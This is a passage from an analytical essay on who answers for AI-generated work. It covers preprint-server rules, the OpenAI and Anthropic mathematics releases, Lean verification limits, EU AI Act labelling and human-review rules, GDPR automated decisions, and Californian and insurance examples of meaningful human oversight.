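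Sigurðsson mentions two exceptions. arXiv treats adding a colleague's name without her knowledge as serious misconduct by the person who added it. If a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper, arXiv lets the collaboration find and punish that member, and may also suspend the member itself. It does not do this for an ordinary team of four. The threat of a ban is presumably meant to make co-authors read one another's sections, and it may do so, but arXiv could achieve much of that with a shorter ban for those who neither wrote the passage nor uploaded the paper.

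### Two papers a month, and SocArXiv's rules

In September 2026 arXiv received 40,363 submissions, up from 20,569 two years earlier, which generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October it has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv works out better practice and improves its tools. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper kept most people well below any such limit.

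The limit rations moderators' time but does not test whether anyone checked the work. Rejected papers count towards it because moderators have to look at those too. According to The Insider, a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so four colleagues can still post eight papers a month between them. The rule will also delay some productive researchers whose papers are sound.

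SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, has had stricter rules since March 2026. Authors may use AI for translation, copy-editing, literature searches and data analysis if they disclose it. They may not use whole paragraphs that a model generated, even after checking them, or submit a paper to which people contributed only prompts. They must also confirm that every source exists and that they have described it accurately.

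The ban on generated paragraphs is a contribution requirement, and it is much harder to enforce than a duty to check. SocArXiv's moderators look for warning signs such as grand theories without evidence, fanciful equations and many short sections with bullet points. These signs are unreliable, because a clumsy human writer may show several of them and a good model may show none. Moderators will reject a paper if its author admits to using generated paragraphs, but may well accept it if the author hides this. Stephen Thaler had the same problem at the European Patent Office, which refused his application because he was open about the machine's part in the invention.

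### Who answered for OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in its own repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A single arXiv submitter posting two papers a month would have needed thirty years to post that many. The manuscripts came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

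When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, a spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for their correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. OpenAI was more cautious about the October release, calling the manuscripts raw research data, not polished papers, and warning that some results without a formal proof might be wrong, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean, the proof-checking language.

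The sign error that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts the next day invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the mistake in an internal audit. Dan Roberts, who leads research at OpenAI, confirmed the withdrawals on X and promised further corrections. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) names Roberts but no mathematician who answers for a particular manuscript.

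A company can evidently correct its mistakes, which is one part of an author's duty, and OpenAI corrected its own faster than many professors do. But a company representative said that OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, so much of the checking fell to people who had not put their names to the work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant. Only one of those seven had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University said that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

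A week before the release, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of prominent mathematicians, published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The paper describes the profession's norm that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group wants a mathematician who fully understands an AI-generated proof to post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it in the usual way. If nobody understands the proof yet, the group says the company should search the literature, credit earlier ideas, write the proof up readably and deposit it in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. The company should also publish the model's name, the prompts and the cost, give a formal proof where possible, and pay for the work of understanding the result without directing that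 work.

OpenAI followed only some of this. It published many formal proofs, summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power it had used and figures on how many problems it had tried. It did not name the model or publish the prompts, and it used its own repository. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports harsher criticism from the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. The association called the release a demonstration of power and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

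AGMAI's advice allows papers without a responsible author, which the ordinary norm does not. This seems sensible, because refusing to look at a correct proof until somebody understands it would stop anyone from learning from it. But a company that has paid for workshops has not promised that any particular theorem is true.

### A paper signed by Claude

Anthropic's December paper on the invariant subspace problem was checked by humans, unlike many of OpenAI's manuscripts. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a note at the end of the paper explains that an internal research model found the proof on 14 November, and that researchers at Anthropic then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the wording. The paper also credits a construction from one of OpenAI's October results, which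 Claude had read while working on the problem. The byline names no person, so only the company answers for the paper.

Weeks earlier, the Associated Press reported, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a different result as his own, obtained with Claude's help. The difference in credit may reflect how much the people did. In August Claude had written a paper on the Riemann zeta function, a formula closely connected with the prime numbers. The staff offered little more than encouragement, such as telling it to "keep going", according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Two of the company's mathematicians then studied and validated the paper (Anthropic, 2026).

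Nobody could easily sign such a paper under the medical editors' criteria, because the people who checked it had not conceived it. Under the norm AGMAI describes, the mathematicians who understood and verified the argument would qualify if they took full responsibility for it. Listing them as authors would give readers someone to question but would misrepresent who found the proof. Naming Claude alone is more candid about the discovery but less useful to readers with questions. Anthropic could have credited the discovery to Claude and also named the researchers who vouch for the proof. ICMJE and arXiv do not accept an AI system in the byline, so Claude's credit would have to go in the text.

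Mathematicians disagree about how far the convention should change. Signatories of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a voluntary code endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, hold that credit and responsibility belong to humans, not automated systems. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, agree that using AI doesn't change the standard of correctness but think that mathematicians must rethink authorship and recognition. Responsibility and credit are easier to discuss separately. There is good reason to insist that a person or an organisation take responsibility, since Claude cannot, but it would be inaccurate to deny that Claude found the proof.

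Two mathematicians who worked on the same problem have already shown what a responsible author does. In January 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that they had solved it, with the opposite answer. Within days someone found a gap that Gallardo and Cowen could not close. They withdrew the paper and promised to make no new announcement until other specialists had reviewed the work. Their colleagues depended on their honesty and on the patience of whoever found the gap.

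### What a computer-checked proof leaves to people

Lean does the slowest part of refereeing, which is checking the argument line by line. The author writes both the theorem and the proof in Lean, and the software normally rejects the file if a wrong sign breaks the argument. The reader doesn't have to trust the author, so it matters much less whether the author is a professor, a student or a program.

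The software checks the theorem as written, which may differ from the theorem the writer had in mind. Suppose somebody wants to prove the famous conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but mistakenly defines "prime" to include every odd number. The statement becomes trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might announce that the conjecture had been proved.

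Such a mistake is a real possibility in work on the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which are infinite-dimensional versions of ordinary space with lengths and angles. It asks whether every bounded linear operator, a well-behaved rule for moving the points of the space, must keep some closed subspace within itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. A closed subspace is one that contains the limits of its sequences. Claude's paper proves that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

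Two small changes to the wording would have ruined the result. A Lean proof about Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles, would have established something old, because mathematicians found counterexamples for such spaces in the 1980s. Without the word "closed", the statement would be false. Starting with a nonzero point, applying the operator repeatedly and taking all finite combinations of the results gives a collection that the operator keeps within itself and that is too small to fill the space.

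Anthropic's files list differences between the Lean version and the paper, such as a weaker kind of limit in the construction of the operator. An outside audit, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), checked each definition and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces and closed subspaces. As a test, the auditors removed the word "closed", and Lean rejected the proof, as it should. They also ran the original through three separate proof checkers, which all accepted it.

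Software can do some of this comparison too. According to Anthropic, when its agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, another program confirmed that their statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Somebody still had to write Mathlib's version correctly, but many people can read it and everyone can reuse it. New problems often have no such reference statement.

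Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whose ideas it uses. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University complained that an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016 was presented as original in one of OpenAI's August results, on packing balls in high-dimensional spaces. A formal proof would not have exposed this, because missing credit doesn't affect whether an argument is valid. The Leiden Declaration accordingly makes human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations as well as for correctness.

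A checker also doesn't decide whether a theorem is worth having. Proofs and Prompts, a collective of geometers, insists in its *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026) that mathematicians must remain the sole judges of a result's interest and that delegating this judgment is never acceptable. A model may well learn to predict which theorems mathematicians will like, and an editor might reasonably use it to sort submissions. The geometers' position is easier to defend if they mean that a theorem is interesting only if it interests somebody.

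Jim Portegies, the mathematician who convened the Leiden group, explains in Vels (2026), in *AI in math*, that referees used to have more time to judge relevance and scientific value because they could rely on authors to answer for accuracy. He doubts that referees will do the extra checking that AI-assisted manuscripts now require. In mathematics, a proof checked by the program Lean would spare them most of that work. A medical referee has no similar program for checking whether the patients in a trial existed, and still depends on an author who can produce the records.

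## Published text in the EU: human review instead of an AI label

Under the second subparagraph of Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses AI to write or alter text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose this. It may leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility, meaning ultimate legal responsibility for publishing it. Medical journals, by contrast, expect authors both to check what an AI system wrote and to disclose that they used it.

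The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, although legislators postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Points 130 to 140 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, but its cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed their effect until formal adoption in all language versions. According to Jones Walker, they appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, so publishers had to follow the rule for about three months before the guidelines formally took effect. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

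### Which texts need a label

A text counts as published if a fairly large, indefinite number of unrelated people could read it, even if they read it at different times or have to pay. A subscription newsletter counts, but a message to a small closed group or a company's internal memo does not.

The text must also aim to inform the public, which means communicating knowledge, opinions or facts, so opinion columns count as well as news reports. Matters of public interest are those that are relevant to society at large and merit public debate, even if only in one town. The Commission lists politics, public services, justice, fundamental rights, security, health, the environment and consumer safety. It adds any economic, financial, political, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. Under this wording, it is arguable whether a restaurant review or a match report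 qualifies.

The Commission's examples are easier to apply than its definitions. Without human review, only the texts on the left need a label.

| Needs a label | Needs no label |
|---|---|
| A listed company's report on its website, with information for investors | A consultant's advice to a client on complying with the law |
| A summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article about a town council's decision | A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it |
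| A lifestyle article comparing the effects of diets on a disease | An advertisement or product description that makes no claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability |
| A weather service's storm warning on social media | A fantasy novel |

The company report and the consultant's advice could contain the same AI analysis, but only the report is public. Under the EU rules, Deloitte's report on Australian welfare penalties would have counted as published once the department that commissioned it put it online. The duty to label falls on the deployer, the professional user of the AI. Deloitte used the AI but the department published the text, so it is not obvious which of them would have had to label it. The guidelines do not discuss such a case, but under them, a deployer whose content passes through several parties should take proportionate steps, such as contract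 terms, so that the label reaches readers.

A chatbot may give a million people much the same account of an election without any editor reviewing it, while a newspaper has to label even one AI summary that it publishes without review. The chatbot's users at least know they are reading a machine's answer, because the Act requires its provider to tell them unless it is obvious.

The label is also required when AI has rewritten only part of a text, as in the diet article. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, notes that the draft guidelines excluded ordinary editing, such as checking spelling or converting a file, from Article 50.

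When a journalist uses AI for her newspaper, the newspaper is the deployer, even if she is a freelancer working under its control. Someone who posts AI-written commentary as a hobby falls outside the AI Act. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* counts a blogger who regularly earns money from such posts as a professional user. Publishers outside the EU must comply if they foresee that people in the EU will read the text.

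### What counts as review

Under the guidelines, human review means the "deliberate examination of the substance of the content" by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include fact-checking. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body has the authority to approve, change or reject the substance of a text, and uses it. The editor's reasons must be substantive, such as a factual error or an unreliable source.

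Either review or control is enough. A retired chemist can review an article on water quality without having the power to stop its publication. An editor-in-chief who knows little chemistry can exercise control over the same article, but she has to make sure that somebody has checked the facts. Neither definition requires a second person. A journalist who wrote the prompt may apparently review the answer herself if she knows the subject, whereas bank supervisors want people other than a model's developers to challenge the model.

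The European Commission also lists checks that do not qualify as human review. Correcting spelling and grammar is not enough, because a correctly spelled sentence can still be false. An editorial policy is not enough on its own, because it sets out only what staff should do. Quick approval by an editor who did not engage with the content does not qualify either.

Automated review does not qualify for the exemption either, even though a program that looks up every figure may well find more mistakes than a tired editor. Publishers can use such programs, and probably should. But if automated checks were enough, a publisher could have one AI system write its articles and another approve them, without anyone reading the text before publication. The Commission gives nearly the same example, with a human editor who only does a superficial grammar check at the end.

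If an AI system modifies, supplements or rewords a text after the editor has signed it off, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated. The exemption no longer applies, because the editor has not approved the published version.

Finally, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility. This can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The Commission says that their identity and contact details should be public and easy to find, for instance in a website's terms and conditions or a printed publication's colophon (the notice that names its publisher). AI labels must meet a higher standard, and one that appears only in terms of use that people rarely read does not count. Readers of a reviewed article may therefore have to search for the name of whoever is responsible for it, and they are not told that AI was involved.

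### One article, three outcomes

Suppose a regional newspaper asks an AI system to turn a laboratory report on drinking water into an article. The laboratory found 61 milligrams of nitrate per litre in a well that supplies part of a village. The EU limit is 50, and too much nitrate is dangerous for babies. The draft gets the numbers right but advises parents to boil the water before preparing a bottle. Boiling does not remove nitrate, and evaporation raises its concentration.

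The exemption applies if the newspaper's environment reporter checks the draft properly. She compares the figures with the laboratory's report, looks up the health advice and finds the mistake. She replaces the advice with the health authority's recommendation to use bottled water, and the editor approves the final version. The newspaper's website gives the publisher's name and address. The newspaper can publish the article without a label, even though a machine wrote most of it.

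Now suppose the reporter is on holiday. The night editor corrects two typing errors, runs the draft through a second AI system, which reports no problems, and approves it four minutes later. He had the authority to reject the article but did not check its content, so the newspaper must label it. The label satisfies Article 50(4), but the dangerous advice still reaches parents. The newspaper would need the label even if the draft had no mistakes, because the exemption depends on whether someone checked the content, not on whether it is correct.

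In the last version, the reporter and the editor do everything properly, but after the editor approves the article, the newspaper's publishing software uses AI to write a shorter version for its phone app. The software changes "one well exceeded the limit" to "the village's water exceeds the limit", which is wrong because most of the village gets its water elsewhere. The short version needs a label unless a person reviews it before it is published. The full article presumably keeps its exemption, since the guidelines refer to "the resulting content".

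If an AI tool only adds a missing comma after the human review, the text probably remains exempt from labelling, because only a "substantive" AI intervention ends the exemption. A reworded headline is harder to classify. The Commission counts an AI translation of a reviewed article as new text that needs its own review, so a newspaper that automatically translates its articles into four other languages must review or label each translation. The simplest precaution is to run every AI tool before the editor signs off and to lock the text afterwards.

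### The Code of Practice and the media's own procedures

On 10 June 2026 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on labelling, drafted by independent experts. Organisations that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission judged the Code adequate on 8 July but added that signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* explains.

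Signatories that want to publish AI-generated text without a label must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must name the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, give their role and contact details, and describe the procedures and the staff assigned to them. Signatories must also publish the contact details, but they need not document each review. When they label a text, they put the EU's "AI" icon or an equivalent at the top, near the headline or in a colophon at the beginning, and where appropriate they may mark only the part that AI produced. If someone reports a missing label with good reason, they must investigate and correct it without undue delay.

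Media companies covered by the European Media Freedom Act have an easier route because they may rely on their existing editorial procedures and professional standards (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). The guidelines also allow this for those that have not signed the code. Krisztina Rozgonyi of the Austrian Academy of Sciences thinks that regular professional editing will qualify, but *Transparency as an Obligation* (Journalism Funders Forum, 2026), which reports her view, calls the threshold vague. She adds that smaller outlets may now have to put their policies in writing.

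This permission is better read as sparing newspapers new paperwork if their editors already check facts. It could also be read as covering any newspaper whose normal procedure is a quick glance, but that is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines, which reject cursory approval and make no exception for the press.

The Media Freedom Act also defines editorial responsibility differently, as effective control over the choice and organisation of programmes or articles, whether or not the person with that control is legally liable. Under Article 50(4), the responsible person must bear the ultimate legal responsibility. A newspaper's publisher normally meets both definitions. The Article 50(4) definition can also apply to organisations outside the media, such as a research centre with a blog or a public agency that issues safety warnings.

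By 18 November, 219 organisations had signed the part of the Code for deployers, according to the European Commission (2026). Much of the list is advertising agencies, consultancies and technology firms. Some news outlets have also signed, mainly Lithuanian and Greek ones such as Delfi, 15min and Dimokratia.gr. Few other publishers have, perhaps because they can rely on their own procedures without signing.

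### Complaints and fines

National market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products comply with EU law, enforce most of Article 50. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. Organisations that have not signed the Code have to explain how they comply by other means and can expect more requests for information. Before the rule took effect, Garina wrote that much would depend on how these authorities interpret it.

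The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A media group with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million, and a local news site with a turnover of €2 million could face up to €60,000. The authority must take into account how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. The deployer pays the fine rather than the editor who made the mistake, whereas American judges fine lawyers personally.

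### What newsrooms ask of themselves

Some newsrooms had stricter rules before the Act applied. In 2023 the Guardian decided that its journalists could include significant AI-generated elements only with human oversight, a senior editor's permission and openness towards readers. That year the Associated Press told its staff not to use generative AI to create text for publication and to treat its output as unvetted source material. The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Reporters Without Borders and other organisations launched in November 2023, expects media outlets to disclose any significant use of AI and to take responsibility for everything they publish.

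The Guardian's rule and the Charter treat checking and disclosure as separate duties, because readers may want to know how a text was produced even if all of it is true. Under Article 50(4), checking removes the duty to disclose. An EU newspaper that follows the Charter will therefore label some articles that the law does not require it to label, and the Code does not prevent this.

Such rules work only if they cover everything a newspaper prints. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement that recommended fifteen books, ten of which did not exist. It credited the invented titles to real writers, including Isabel Allende. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, had used AI to write the list for King Features, which sells ready-made material to newspapers, and admitted that he had not checked the result. The newspaper's editors had not reviewed it either.

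Any editor could have found the problem by searching for a few of the titles, so the supplement would have failed the Commission's test of human review. But Article 50(4) might not have required a label. A list of holiday reading may not be a matter of public interest, although the Commission's reference to cultural developments leaves some doubt. The newspaper may also not have been the deployer, since it did not decide whether or how to use AI. The guidelines exclude broadcasters and others who only pass on third-party content, and a newspaper that buys a finished supplement seems similar. The duty would then have fallen on King Features or the freelancer. The guidelines encourage those who pass on content to preserve existing labels, but this supplement had none.

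### Checking, labelling or claiming to have checked

The rule gives publishers that do not want a label a good reason to check their texts, which may be its most useful effect. A reporter who looks up the advice on nitrate makes an article more accurate, while a label only tells readers that AI was involved. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, companies that publish many AI-assisted articles face a choice between labelling them and documenting a qualified editorial process.

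An AI label may deter readers. Jones Walker cites industry research in which disclosing the use of generative AI substantially reduced clicks on an advertisement. The effect may differ for news articles, but publishers are likely to worry about it. The firm also mentions research on misinformation warnings, which found that when some false items carry a warning, people tend to find the others more believable. If AI labels work the same way, a publisher that wrongly omits one will seem more credible because other publishers comply.

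The cheapest option is therefore to skip the review and claim the exemption anyway. In an invented example, the local news site has a turnover of €2 million and publishes 300 AI-written articles a month, and a proper review takes an hour at €40. Reviewing them all would cost €144,000 a year, while the maximum fine is €60,000, so a dishonest owner would save money even if the authority fined the site the maximum once a year. However, the authority could fine the site repeatedly, and a scandal could cost it more than any fine. The lower limit for small companies protects honest local newspapers as well as sites that publish hundreds of unchecked articles, and the authority has to tell them apart.

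It will often be hard to prove that nobody checked a text. A reader who sees no label has little reason to suspect AI or complain. Article 50 also requires the companies that provide AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it, and authorities can use the detection tools for free. A watermark may show that AI wrote an article, but it would also be there if a reporter had checked every sentence and found nothing to correct. An invented quotation is better evidence that nobody checked, although careful reviewers sometimes miss one.

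The best evidence would be a record of each review, with the reviewer's name, the time and the changes made. The Code doesn't require one, and states that its commitments on review must not affect media freedom or the protection of journalists' sources. Protecting sources is a good reason not to make newspapers file notes on every article, since the notes could reveal whom a reporter had called. That reason doesn't apply to a listed company's investor report or a storm warning, where there is usually no source to protect. For the press, a dated version history would be a reasonable compromise, because most publishing software saves one anyway. It would show, for example, that an editor had an article open for four minutes and changed two words.

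## Analysis that decides something about a person

Labels and editors protect readers in general, but an AI analysis of one person can lead to that person being denied a loan, a job or an operation, so the law gives them individual rights. The AI usually produces a score or a recommendation that an employee acts on, which makes it hard to tell when an analysis has become a decision.

### When a credit score is already a decision

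Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online loan application and online recruitment without human intervention.

SCHUFA, a German company, calculates how likely consumers are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

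The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low, so the score seriously affected the applicant even though a bank sent the refusal. Calculating the score is therefore an automated decision in its own right if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

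The judges wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached it. As Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the ruling puts the duties on the agency as well as the lender. An employer that scores applicants with its own software leaves no such gap, so its case depends on whether a person really took part in the decision.

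The meaning of "draws strongly" is less clear, and Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question. A bank clearly draws strongly on a score if it refuses everyone below a cut-off, but it may not if it weighs the score against payslips and a conversation with the customer. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the answer depends mainly on how lenders behave, and the judges left it to the German court to establish this for OQ. The same score could then be a decision at one bank and background information at another, and the agency that calculates it may not know which.

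Article 22 is a prohibition, so a company breaks it even if nobody complains. It allows an automated decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Human review can come before the decision, in which case Article 22 may not apply, or afterwards as a remedy.

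### What makes human involvement meaningful

Under the 2018 guidelines on automated decisions from the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the computer's result without any real influence on it.

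An Amsterdam appeals court applied this standard to Uber in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud, and argued that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that the employees' role was little more than symbolic, and that Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. Evidently a company must be able to describe what the reviewer knew and did, because proving that a person was present isn't enough. Breaches of Article 22 can bring fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

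### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is normally high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or grading exams. Human involvement doesn't change the classification, even if the person has full power to overturn the result. A tool that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk even if people carefully read every application. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, describes a narrower rule, that human involvement makes no difference if the person can't overturn the result.

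Once a system is high-risk, the Act requires human oversight. Article 14 obliges the provider to build the system so that an overseer can, as far as is appropriate:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong, for instance when a ranking tool misreads every foreign diploma;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly, for instance by knowing whether "61 out of 100" predicts success in the job or only measures resemblance to past employees;
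4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. That rules out a trainee without the authority to contradict the head of sales, or a senior recruiter who was never trained in how the tool scores people. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. An applicant harmed by the resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

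These duties mainly concern what the overseer is able to do, and much less whether she does it. Article 14 generally requires a check of each result only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. For other systems, an employer could assign a trained recruiter with full authority who never opens an application. It is doubtful that Article 26 alone would forbid this unless the provider's instructions require her to read the applications.

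Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, also points out that an inspector can see that the company appointed and trained somebody, but not whether that person could catch a mistake. The duty on automation bias has the same weakness. The 2025 paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that a duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce, and that focusing on providers does not adequately deal with design and context as causes. The employer sets the context, and if it gives a recruiter two minutes for each application, the provider's manual will not help her much.

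### Why the duties start in December 2027

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. As Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including employment and access to essential services. For AI built into regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028.

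One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are not ready. Providers that follow official standards can presume that they comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

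Systems on the market before a cut-off date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until December 2027, an EU applicant who objects to a machine's part in her rejection has to rely on Article 22 and on discrimination law.

### Exceptions that depend on the human's part

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if it does one of four limited jobs:

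- a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned forms into text or finding duplicates;
- improving the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as making an official's finished decision easier to read;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing files or giving an official general references to the relevant law.

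Here the human's role does matter, because it helps show what task the system performs. Correcting the wording of a finished decision counts as improving human work, but proposing a substantially different decision does not. A system that compares a teacher's marks with her earlier ones may flag an oddity, but "proper" review then requires someone to reconsider the marks along with what the teacher originally took into account. The provider can't get an exemption just by writing "a human must approve the result" in the manual. It must also document its own assessment before putting the system on the market, as Hogan Lovells notes.

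None of the four exceptions applies if the system profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or likely performance. In one of the European Commission's examples, a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions might otherwise be exempt, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews.

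Profiling is the main obstacle to exempting hiring tools. Software that arranges information from CVs in a searchable database is exempt, and so is software that schedules interviews or confirms that an applicant is a member of the bar, but software that scores or ranks applicants evaluates them personally. A summary that lists every applicant's jobs and diplomas in the same order describes them, but it starts to assess an applicant if it calls her a "natural leader". Splitting the work between several programs does not help a provider qualify, since the Commission would assess them together if their joint output influences the decision.

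The guidelines are a non-binding draft published in May 2026. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

### Judges and their research tools

Annex III also includes AI that helps judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. In the Commission's view, an ordinary search engine does neither. A judge can search for judgments by keyword, or put a question to a national case-law database in plain language and get summaries of the results, without using a high-risk system. Software that analyses the facts of the case before her, selects precedents and suggests how they apply is high-risk, even if it doesn't recommend a verdict and she is free to reject all its suggestions.

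Software that works on a judgment the judge has already drafted can be exempt. It may improve the style, or compare the draft with the case file and list factual points the judge has not addressed, as long as it does not suggest the answers. Software that sorts new claims into contract and inheritance cases is also exempt. It is not exempt if it also recommends whether to admit a claim, even if court staff review the recommendation.

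This distinction between finding law and interpreting it will be hard to maintain with language models. A judge could type the facts of her case into the plain-language search box and get back precedents that fit them. The database would presumably remain exempt, because its classification depends on what the provider intended it for, not on what one judge typed. The same tool is outside this category when a lawyer uses it, since a lawyer does not act on the court's behalf. Her duty to check the cases comes from signing the brief.

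### California's definition of human involvement

California has written a definition of human involvement into its privacy rules. Regulations that the state's privacy agency completed in September 2025 cover technology that replaces people, or substantially replaces them, in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. It substantially replaces them if a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

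1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

Knowledge and authority correspond roughly to the competence and authority in Article 26 of the AI Act. The requirement to analyse the information goes further, because it concerns what the person did in each case. An experienced recruiter who is free to overrule the software is not involved if she never looks at the application.

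If any of the three elements is missing, the business must tell people before it uses the technology on them and explain on request how it used the technology in their case. It must normally also let them opt out. An employer need not offer the opt-out for hiring if it uses the tool only to judge whether applicants can do the work, and the tool does that job without unlawful discrimination. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

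Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially helped a person to decide, but the agency dropped this in 2025. Unlike an EU provider of a ranking tool, a Californian employer can therefore avoid these duties by properly involving a person in the decision, which gives it a reason to do so. But applicants in California may never learn that software ranked them, because the employer itself judges whether its recruiter was sufficiently involved. The state's employment discrimination rules still protect them, and since October 2025 have expressly covered automated systems that only assist a human decision.

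### Doctors and insurance denials

American health insurers often refuse to pay for treatment that they consider medically unnecessary. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system let it handle routine claims faster. A doctor had signed every denial, so a rule that required only a doctor's signature would not have prevented them.

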